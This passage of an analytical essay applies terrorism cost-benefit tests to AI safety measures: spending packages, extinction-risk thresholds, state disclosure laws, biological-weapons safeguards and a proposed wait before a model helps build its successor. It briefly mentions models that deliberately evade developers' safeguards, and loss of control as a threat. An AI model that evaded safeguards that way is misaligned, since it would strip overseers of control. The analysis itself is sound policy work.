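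1. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the century is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or 17 percent.
2. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is 1.85 percent per decade.
3. They define a catastrophe as killing at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, so each person's risk of dying in one is at least 5/9 of 1.85 percent, or 1.03 percent.
4. About 6 percent of Americans will die of something else during the decade, which leaves a risk of about 1 percent.

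That is roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same period. More than half of the risk comes from Ord's estimate for AI, which Shulman and Thornley call the most speculative of the three.

Their package costs $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They expect it to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total, and their best guess is 0.5 points. The package breaks even at about 0.06 points. To make the 0.1-point reduction plausible, they ask the reader to imagine 1,000 worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This helps a reader picture the claim but gives no evidence for it.

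Shulman and Thornley claim that this case needs no appeal to future generations, and their arithmetic supports the claim. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and that share of their cautious $646 billion estimate is $517 billion. The benefits therefore exceed the package's cost even if people born later are ignored, provided the 0.1-point figure is right.

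The package is much less informative about AI than its title suggests, because about $300 billion of the $320 billion is for protection against biological threats, including $122 billion for a network to detect new germs in wastewater. AI safety research and governance get up to $10 billion, about 3 percent of the total.

The biological measures have a separate, stronger justification. If they lowered the yearly chance of another $16 trillion pandemic like Covid-19 from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, they would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than they cost. This calculation uses an observed frequency, as Mueller and Stewart usually do, so nobody has to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

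Tested separately at the same cautious values, the $10 billion for AI breaks even if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. That is 0.15 percent of the AI risk implied by Ord's estimate, or about 3 percent of the risk implied by Karger's superforecasters (extension). The required reduction is modest by either estimate, but a favorable result for the whole package is not evidence that the AI spending would achieve it.

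### Passing on average and failing at the margin

A package can pass the proportionality test while some of its parts fail. Suppose half of the $400 billion pays for the best measures and lowers the risk by 0.08 points, while the other half lowers it by 0.02. The better half is worth $517 billion. The worse half costs $200 billion and is worth only $129 billion. The whole package still passes, but a government that dropped the worse half would be $71 billion better off.

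Spending within each measure also has to be assessed in increments, because the last billion dollars spent on a measure usually achieves less than the first. A government should stop when the next billion would bring less than $1 billion in benefits, and that point may come well before $400 billion.

Shulman and Thornley can fairly reply that they deliberately chose a low value of life, a high discount rate and a small risk reduction. If the package lowers the risk by 0.5 points, every benefit in the example is five times as large, and even the worse half is worth $646 billion. On less cautious assumptions throughout, they put the benefit of the package at more than 20 times its cost. The parts would then have to differ enormously for many of them to fail the test. But with this reply they can no longer claim that the measures pass even on cautious assumptions, and they have to rely on the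 0.5-point reduction, which is a guess.

The margin also differs between countries. A country with a fifth of America's population would get about a fifth of the benefit, $129 billion, from the same $400 billion package, even if it valued each life as highly as America does. The package would pass that country's test only if other countries shared the cost. Shulman and Thornley recommend agreements to do this, though countries often fail to reach such agreements even when all would gain.

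### How much risk to accept before building AI at all

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner compare two futures. In one, people keep control of the important decisions and the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year. In the other, they hand those decisions to an AI that makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year but may immediately kill everyone. Growiec and Prettner think slow human decisions would make growth that fast impossible.

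Their main result in the 2026 version of the paper is that society should build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. (One passage gives 0.0028 percent, which is a slip.) If extinction is certain but delayed, building the AI is worthwhile only if the delay is at least 196 years. Both thresholds are based on a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent a year.

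How much risk a society should accept depends heavily on risk aversion. When risk aversion is above 1, the satisfaction people can get from consumption has a ceiling, however rich they become. A society already close to that ceiling gains almost nothing from faster growth, so it should accept almost no risk.

How close people are to the ceiling depends on how far they live above subsistence, the level at which Growiec and Prettner value life at zero. Their published thresholds imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which would put subsistence at $1 a year for someone who spends $47,000. People that far above subsistence already have more than 99 percent of the satisfaction that consumption can ever give them. If subsistence is $500 a year instead, the threshold rises from 0.28 percent to about 6 percent.

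The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, while Jones uses a value of 6 years. The last column of the table shows the thresholds with Jones's value and everything else unchanged.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction, as published | Recalculated with a year of life worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any chance short of certainty | Any chance short of certainty |
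| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

With this value of life, the risk society should accept rises from the published 0.28 percent to 16 percent, and the shortest acceptable delay before extinction falls from 196 years to about 63. Higher risk aversion still justifies more caution, but the claim that AI must be almost perfectly safe before anyone builds it depends on a value of life that no regulator uses.

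Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much society should pay to make AI safe if nobody can stop its development. With a risk aversion of 1, removing a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to about 80 percent. Removing a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction, followed by a 1 percent chance 50 years later, is still worth about 25 percent.

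Giving up these shares would be less painful than it sounds, because consumption in this future grows by 30 percent a year. People who gave up 87.5 percent of it would be consuming more than they do today within seven years. Growiec and Prettner also assume that the payment buys complete safety, with no term for effectiveness, so their figures are the most that perfect protection could be worth. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal," but a society can value safety very highly and still lack useful measures to spend the money on.

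### The same equation with different inputs

All these calculations contain the four terms of Mueller and Stewart's equation. They differ in which terms they assume and which they solve for.

| Term | Mueller and Stewart | Jones | Shulman and Thornley | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Solved for, as a break-even rate | 1% over ten years | 1.85% over ten years, from three threats | Solved for, or assumed |
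| Loss | $100 million to $5 trillion | Everyone's remaining life | At least 5 billion deaths, counting only Americans' share | Everyone's life and all future growth |
| Risk reduction | 45% | 33% at the recommended budget | About 5% | 100% |
| Cost | $75 billion a year | Solved for | $400 billion over ten years | Solved for, or the growth given up |

The economists reach the opposite verdict because the loss they consider is much larger, not because they expect more from protection. On Jones's curve, spending $75 billion a year for ten years would remove less than 1 percent of the risk from AI, far below the 45 percent reduction that Mueller and Stewart credited to the same yearly sum.

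Putting the economists' probabilities into Mueller and Stewart's equation gives the share of the extinction risk that each budget would have to remove to break even (extension). The table counts only American lives. Jones's 1 percent probability over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year.

| Yearly budget | Risk of 1 in 1,000 a year (Jones) | Risk of 1 in 20,500 a year (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|
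| $2 billion, about what donors and the British institute spend | 0.06% | 1.2% |
| $75 billion, the increase in homeland security spending | 2.2% | 45% |
| $310 billion, or 1% of GDP | 9% | Cannot break even |
| $4.9 trillion, or 15.8% of GDP | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |

A skeptic who accepts the superforecasters' estimate can therefore reject Jones's figure of 1 percent of GDP without disputing anything else, because that spending would exceed the entire expected loss. Rejecting $2 billion is harder, because the skeptic would have to argue that the work removes less than 1.2 percent of the risk or that the true risk is much lower than the superforecasters' estimate.

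Mueller and Stewart's conclusion would reverse if the yearly chance of a $5 trillion nuclear attack were above 3.3 percent and the new spending removed 45 percent of that risk. It would also reverse if the country faced one attack a year on the scale of the London bombings and the same protection cost less than about 3 percent of what the United States added.

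## Testing three AI safety measures one at a time

Mueller and Stewart learned most about aviation security by testing each measure separately. The cockpit door passed their cost-benefit test because it was cheap and protected every flight, while air marshals failed it because they were expensive and traveled on at most one flight in ten.

The table shows the same cost-benefit test applied to three AI safety measures. The costs are assumptions, and all the arithmetic in the table and below is illustrative.

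| Measure | Harm it addresses | Assumed cost | Break-even point | What would overturn the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, incident reports and audits | Misuse and loss of control | $100 million a year | Averts one $200 billion event every 2,000 years | Nobody acts on the reports |
| Safeguards against help with biological weapons | Misuse | $1 billion a year | Prevents 100 deaths a year | AI adds little to the danger, or attackers get the same help elsewhere |
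| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Loss of control | $60 billion | Lowers the chance of extinction by 2 in 100,000 | The wait achieves nothing, or a less careful rival gains from it |

### Disclosure, incident reports and audits

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of the most advanced AI models. The three laws follow one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm. California's version, as Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists its duties, requires developers to:

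- publish a plan that states which abilities would make a model catastrophically dangerous and what the company will do about them, and review it every year
- publish a report on each new model, including an assessment of catastrophic risks
- send the state an assessment every three months of the risks from using models inside the company
- tell the truth about these risks and about whether they are following their plan.

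California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that these incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. New York allows 72 hours for a report.

Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the requirement starts in 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher fine is only 0.6 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that needs an audit, so the law relies heavily on companies' concern for their reputations.

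None of this requires a company to meet any particular standard of model safety. In its analysis of an early draft of SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out that the bill only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The Illinois auditors will check whether companies keep their own commitments, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass, though the audit makes it harder for a company with a strong plan to abandon it quietly.

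The earlier estimate of compliance costs was $7 million a year for each of ten developers. Allowing another $3 million each for audits brings the total to $100 million, and the break-even point is:

$100 million ÷ $200 billion = 1 event averted every 2,000 years

The $200 billion loss is about the same as the loss from 9/11. If such an event would otherwise happen once every 20 years, the laws would break even by removing 1 percent of the risk. Counting only American lives, they would also break even by removing 0.06 percent of the extinction risk that Karger's superforecasters estimated.

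Those thresholds are low, but nobody has measured whether the laws meet them. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. The reports help only if they change a decision, for example by leading another developer to fix the same fault in its own model.

Like the cockpit door, the laws cost little and apply widely. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers estimated the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so a large developer can hardly avoid the laws by leaving those states. But unlike a locked door, which stops a hijacker even when no one is paying attention, a report helps only if someone acts on it. After a few years, the states could count how many reports led a company or an agency to change a decision. Until then, there is not enough evidence to tell whether the laws work as well as the door.

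### Safeguards against help with biological weapons

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests about biology, and many add classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. This measure is the closest of the three to counterterrorism because the harm comes from human attackers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on how much AI helps novices with such work. In this randomized trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models available in mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,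 with the safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

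Other results from the trial were less reassuring. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into virologists, but only weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

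Developers have since become more cautious. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached its threshold for helping with chemical or biological weapons that already exist. In November, it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for new kinds of weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. These judgments determine which protections a company applies, but do not measure how much more likely an attack has become.

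Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to supply that missing estimate. Righetti, who was also a senior author of the trial, considered what would happen if AI passed two tests. It would have to enable an extra 10 percent of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also help them produce a workable plan of attack. The calculation covers only individuals and very small groups:

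1. The number of people who could engineer such a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000.
2. Almost none of them would try. Righetti's figures imply about one attempt every 20 years, compared with one every 130 years without the AI.
3. About one attempt in five starts an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent.
4. An epidemic could kill anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million people. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

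Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was somewhat lower, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti's 90 percent range for deaths with the AI is very wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

A skeptic can start with the second step. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Righetti's model already assumes that very few capable people would attack, which is why its starting risk is so low. But it has to estimate the rate of attempts from a handful of cases, and if the true rate is a tenth of the estimate, the benefit of any safeguard is also a tenth as large.

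Suppose safeguards cost developers a total of $1 billion a year, including the time lost by honest biologists whose questions a model refuses. If each life saved is valued at $10 million, the safeguards break even by preventing 100 deaths a year. In the earlier example, where attackers switch to another model, a safeguard that blocked 90 percent of them reduced the risk by only 30 percent. Under Righetti's estimate, a 30 percent reduction prevents 3,600 deaths a year if AI has passed both of Righetti's tests, and none if it has not. The safeguards are worth their cost if the chance that AI has passed both tests is at least 3 percent (extension).

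For the models of mid-2025, the chance may have been lower than that. Righetti's first test requires a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of people who succeed. Hong and colleagues observed a fall of 1.4 points, and a standard calculation from their counts shows that a rise of more than about 7 points is unlikely (extension). For the models of late 2026, a chance below 3 percent would be hard to defend, given what developers now say about them. A new trial with current models would help settle the question and would probably cost a tiny fraction of $1 billion.

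Two other assumptions matter as much. The first is whose deaths the government counts. If it counted only Americans, and they made up 4 percent of the victims, matching their share of the world's population, only 144 of the prevented deaths would count. The safeguards would then break even only if the chance were about 70 percent. The second is how many blocked attackers could get the same help from a model without safeguards. If 95 percent could, the required chance would rise from 3 percent to about 19 percent, even counting every victim.

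The Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk survey gives more support to the measure. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that the experts surveyed estimated that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic back close to the 0.3 percent they had expected without more capable AI. Because the experts judged the two protections together, their estimate does not show how much of the reduction comes from the AI safeguards. DNA screening may account for most of it, since it applies to every customer of the companies that screen, whichever AI model the customer used.

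Good safeguards on every capable model would work like cockpit doors, which a hijacker faces on every flight. But if attackers can easily find a capable model without good safeguards, the safeguards on other models are more like an air marshal, who is usually on a different plane. Nobody has good data on how many attackers would find help elsewhere.

### A wait before a new model helps build the next

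AI companies use their models to help develop new ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries about full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor without people intervening or understanding the process. AI cannot yet do this, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law to slow it down. A company that trained a model much more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait considerably.

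The proposed wait addresses loss of control because it would give people time to examine a model before it influences the next one. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on an AI safety forum, annawang (2026) describes how a similar rule could work. The company would send an outside auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, then use the model only for safety testing until the period ended. According to the post, some problems are hard to find in a short test, such as those that appear when many copies of a model work together or when one works on a long task.

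To estimate the cost, suppose the AI that arrives later because of the wait would add 1 percent of American GDP a year, or about $310 billion. A delay of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, then costs a little over $60 billion. With the earlier figure of $3.4 quadrillion for the loss of all American lives, the break-even point is:

$60 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion = a fall of about 2 in 100,000 in the chance of extinction

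That is 0.5 percent of the AI extinction risk that Karger's superforecasters expected by 2100. If the delayed AI would add 10 percent of GDP a year, the wait would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 2 in 10,000. The required reduction could also be larger if the wait delayed a medical treatment.

A 75-day wait could delay progress by more or less than 75 days, because companies would continue their research with the previous model, but the waits for successive models would add up. Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated for the same organization that waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar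 work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland generously assumed that the rule would apply to every small improvement in a model. With a 126-day delay, the cost is about $107 billion and the break-even point is 3 in 100,000 (extension), so the longer delay barely changes the result.

Many of the people most worried about AI think the wait would achieve too little. Lifland supports it as a first step but believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had argued for gaining "an extra year or two," and 126 days is well short of that. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for its own models. Gould and Bostock calculate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days if every company did the same. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,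 compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour.

A measure can be far too small to make AI safe and still be worth its cost. Suppose a one-year delay would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and a shorter delay would lower it proportionally. A delay of 126 days would then lower the chance by about 34 in 100,000, more than ten times the break-even figure (extension). Häggström's objection defeats this argument only if the benefit isn't proportional to the length of the delay. It might not be if making superintelligence safe takes a decade of research, because four extra months would help little when a solution is still ten years away.

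How a company uses the time also matters. In Gan's model, a similar rule, the research lag, made a catastrophe more likely when safety research achieved little. Anthropic separately postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The number alone does not show how serious the issues were. Lifland estimates that the postponement delayed dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though the delay may be slightly longer. If so, Anthropic got the benefit mainly by reassigning people, which a company can do without a waiting period.

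Rivals could also catch up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that bound every American developer would largely solve that problem within the country, but it would not bind Chinese companies. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar," put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). If China kept its present pace, a delay of 126 days would use up roughly half to two-thirds of that lead.

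*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less advanced models to learn from and less to steal. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. These arguments make it less likely that waiting would give China the lead, but they do not rule it out.

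Even a small chance that the wait lets a less careful developer take the lead could reverse the result. Suppose that chance is 1 percent, and that such a change of leader would raise the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point. The wait would then add a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is five times the risk reduction it needs to break even (extension).

Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than government approval of models. Under product liability, people harmed by a product can sue the company that made it. This gives a company a good reason to prevent harms it could afford to pay for. It works poorly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules and add regulation.

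The wait would cost $60 billion, as much as 50 years of the air marshal program. But the possible loss is thousands of times larger than in any hijacking, so a high cost alone cannot rule the wait out. The evidence does not show whether the wait would reduce the risk by more than 2 in 100,000, reduce it by less, or increase it. Anthropic's 14-day experiment could provide some evidence if the company published what its testers found each day. If they were still finding serious faults on the fourteenth day, the case for a longer wait would be stronger.

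## Deciding when the numbers cannot be trusted

The proportionality test requires a probability and a risk reduction. For some AI safety measures, such as waiting before using a new model to help build the next one, nobody has a reliable figure for either. Regulators, lawyers and economists have proposed several rules for cases like this. Most still require an estimate of probability, though often a much rougher one.

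### Drawing a line at acceptable risk

An official who uses an acceptable-risk threshold only has to know whether a risk is above or below it. Mueller and Stewart based their threshold on past regulatory decisions. In 132 American decisions about cancer-causing substances in the environment, regulators never acted when a person's yearly risk of death was below 1 in 700,000. Regulators in several developed countries generally find a risk unacceptable if it is above 1 in 10,000, or perhaps 1 in 100,000.

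The table compares these lines with some ordinary hazards and with the AI estimates discussed earlier.

| Risk to one person | Yearly chance of death |
|---|---|
| Extinction by AI, Jones's assumption | 1 in 1,000 |
| Extinction by AI, Karger's AI experts | 1 in 2,600 |
| Traffic accident, United States, 2008 | 1 in 8,200 |
| Extinction by AI, Karger's superforecasters | 1 in 20,500 |
| Homicide, United States, 2006 | 1 in 22,000 |
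| **Border of unacceptable risk** | **1 in 100,000** |
| **Level below which regulators never acted** | **1 in 700,000** |
| Drowning in a bathtub, United States, 2003 | 1 in 950,000 |
| Terrorism, United States, 1970–2012 | 1 in 4 million |

An American's risk of being killed by terrorism is well below both thresholds. Terrorism would have to kill more than 3,000 Americans a year for the annual risk to reach 1 in 100,000. Mueller and Stewart compare that toll to eighteen Oklahoma City bombings a year.

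They found only one case in which the Department of Homeland Security publicly judged a risk acceptable, and it did so by accident. When asked whether X-ray body scanners could cause cancer, John Pistole, the official in charge, replied that the exposure was well within safety standards. The cancer risk from one scan was about 1 in 60 million. The chance that terrorists would kill a passenger on any one flight was about 1 in 90 million, so by Pistole's standard that risk was already acceptable.

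All three AI estimates are above the threshold for acceptable risk. Jones's 1 percent over ten years is 100 times the threshold, and the superforecasters' estimate is about five times the threshold. A skeptic could call the risk acceptable under this rule only by estimating the chance of extinction by 2100 at less than about 0.08 percent (extension).

A risk above the line deserves attention, but the line does not show how much to spend on it. Driving is far above the line, and people accept the danger because cars are useful. Mueller and Stewart point out that closing every floor above ground level would save the few thousand Americans who die each year in falls from buildings, yet nobody proposes it. A very cheap precaution can also be worth taking against a risk below the line.

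AI rules have so far set no yearly limit on risk. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't specify a probability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published the same year, lets each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

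In 2025, Max Tegmark came closer to proposing a numerical limit. He urged AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system before building one, as physicists had calculated the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in a 1959 article that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the bomb project if that chance had been above about three in a million. Jones's 1 percent is more than 3,000 times as high. The physicists could work from known laws about how atoms react, but nobody has equivalent laws for AI.

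The 1 in 100,000 line also treats each person's risk separately, although a risk of extinction threatens everyone at once. Some safety rules set stricter limits for accidents that kill more people. Under a Dutch guideline for hazardous sites, an accident that kills 10 people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 people no more than once in 10 million years. The permitted frequency falls by a factor of 100 when the number of deaths rises by a factor of 10. If the same rule applied to 8 billion deaths, the limit would be about one extinction in 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> years, and nobody could show that any technology met it (extension).

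### Whether governments should be risk neutral

The Dutch guideline is risk averse because it treats one accident with 100 deaths as worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each. Mueller and Stewart think officials should usually be risk neutral and base decisions on average estimates rather than pessimistic ones, as the White House budget office requires.

Stewart and Mueller argue that governments are normally risk-neutral because they can absorb losses that would bankrupt an individual. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $300, but the owner may sensibly pay $500 for insurance because losing the house would ruin them. A government that owns thousands of such houses can expect about one in 1,000 to burn each year, so it has no reason to pay the extra $200 per house.

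Risk aversion could still explain the spending after 9/11. To test this, *Homeland security* (Stewart, Ellingwood and Mueller, 2011) calculates how risk averse an official would have to be to find the extra $75 billion a year as attractive as no extra spending. It finds that the official would need a "considerable" degree of aversion.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Aviation Security, Risk Assessment, and Risk Aversion for Public Decisionmaking*, asked the same question about air marshals. They varied the uncertain inputs at random and counted how often an official much more risk-averse than those at almost any other agency would want to keep the program. They later reported that, with a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack, this official would want to keep it 48 percent of the time, and so would be slightly more likely to drop it.

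Stewart and Mueller accept modest risk aversion when costs and benefits are very uncertain. Britain's workplace safety regulator expects employers to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. In practice, this can often mean accepting a cost three times the benefit, and sometimes ten times. Stewart and Mueller used a factor of three for protection against airline bombings. With that factor, bomb-sniffing dogs pass the test because they return 44 cents per dollar, but air marshals still fail because they return two cents.

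The same allowance makes little difference to terrorism as a whole. To pass with a factor of ten, the extra security spending would still need 167 attacks a year like the one attempted in Times Square. The allowance matters more for AI. A $75 billion program that removed 1 percent of the extinction risk would pass if the yearly chance of extinction were above 1 in 4,500, instead of 1 in 450 (extension). It would then pass on the AI experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

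The case for risk neutrality is weaker for extinction. A risk-neutral official considers 340 certain deaths as bad as a one-in-a-million chance that all 340 million Americans die. This works well for a government that takes thousands of separate risks, because its good and bad luck roughly cancel out over time. But no government could absorb the loss from extinction, and nobody would be left to benefit from later good luck.

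This is a good reason for some extra caution, but it does not show how much. It also does not always favor the safety measure, because a delay that might help a less careful rival also risks extinction.

### Precaution and the risks it creates

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. In its best-known form, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something risky to first prove that it is safe.

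Environmentalists are the best-known supporters of the precautionary principle, but Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, argue that George W. Bush in effect adopted it too. His 2002 National Security Strategy called for action against threats "before they are fully formed," even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. The American and British governments also shifted the burden to Iraq to prove that it had no weapons of mass destruction. Stern and Wiener observe that the right tends to favor precaution in national security and oppose it for the environment, while the left tends to do the opposite.

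They warn that a government that acts early as a precaution is less likely to miss a real threat but more likely to fight an imaginary one. Acting can also create new dangers. In Iraq, the invaders found no stockpiles of the weapons they had gone to war over, and the war killed a great many people. A government cannot easily prove that it does not have such weapons, so strictly requiring that proof can condemn innocent governments as well as guilty ones.

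Stern and Wiener recommended being "precautionary about the Precautionary Principle." They wanted officials to list every risk that a measure increases as well as those it reduces. A White House office already reviewed health and environmental rules in roughly this way, and the two wanted a similar review for counterterrorism. In a similar review for AI, officials would have to count both the chance that a waiting period helps a less careful rival and the chance that doing nothing leads to catastrophe.

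Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges governments to take precautions against extinction by AI. Their argument has three main steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it covers dangerous technologies as well as the environment.
2. Human rights treaties oblige governments to protect life, which includes acting against threats that are still uncertain.
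3. Many experts think AI could cause human extinction, so governments must regulate it even though scientists disagree about the danger.

Druzin and colleagues' best point is that waiting for proof can be fatal. During climate negotiations in 1991, a representative of small island states said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They also cite a tribunal's opinion that governments must take care when there are "plausible indications of potential risks," a much lower standard than proof.

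The first step is the most doubtful. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that some lawyers apply it only to the environment, and that on a weaker reading it permits regulation without requiring it. Their proposal that developers must prove their products safe has even less support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. So the law gives governments a useful defense for regulating AI, but it probably does not require them to regulate.

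Druzin and colleagues also write that no purpose could justify AI development if it led to human extinction. That is true, but they are judging the risk only by its worst outcome. By the same reasoning, nobody could justify a vaccine laboratory from which a deadly germ might escape.

Cass Sunstein, who named probability neglect, offers a narrower version. He criticizes strong precaution as paralyzing, because regulation, inaction and everything in between carry some risk. But where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability, he supports an Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Under this principle, officials can set a large margin of safety and choose the least costly way to achieve it.

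To prevent nuclear terrorism, the principle would favor securing nuclear material over most of the $75 billion in spending on general protection. For AI, it favors tests, secure storage of dangerous models and safeguards against weapons. It supports a long halt only if cheaper measures would leave too much danger.

### When the expected loss has no limit

Expected loss can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 2 chance of costing $1 billion, a 1 in 4 chance of costing $2 billion, a 1 in 8 chance of costing $4 billion, and so on forever. Each possibility adds $500 million to the expected loss:

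(1/2 × $1 billion) + (1/4 × $2 billion) + (1/8 × $4 billion) + … = no limit

The total keeps growing because the chance only halves each time the loss doubles. If the chance fell by three-quarters each time instead, each possibility would add half as much as the one before, and the total would be finite. The expected loss therefore has a limit only if the worst outcomes become less likely fast enough, and how fast they do is the hardest thing to learn from experience.

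The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) applied this idea to climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Nobody has observed extreme warming, so analysts have to allow some chance of very bad outcomes, which gives the distribution of losses a fat tail. Weitzman also assumed that losing a dollar does more harm the closer people are to having nothing. Under these two assumptions, there is no limit to what society should give up now to have a little more in the worst case. He did not conclude that society should give up everything. An analyst can avoid the infinite result by capping the possible loss, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

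William Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and having nothing is infinitely bad. Taken literally, the second condition means people should pay any amount to remove even a minute chance of extinction, which they plainly do not do. Nordhaus also thought a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together while governments failed to respond.

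Terrorism has a fat tail, but its expected loss is still finite. On the power law that Clauset and Woodard fitted, doubling the death toll makes an attack about 2.6 times as rare. Each doubling of the death toll therefore adds about three-quarters as much to expected deaths as the one before, which keeps the total finite (extension).

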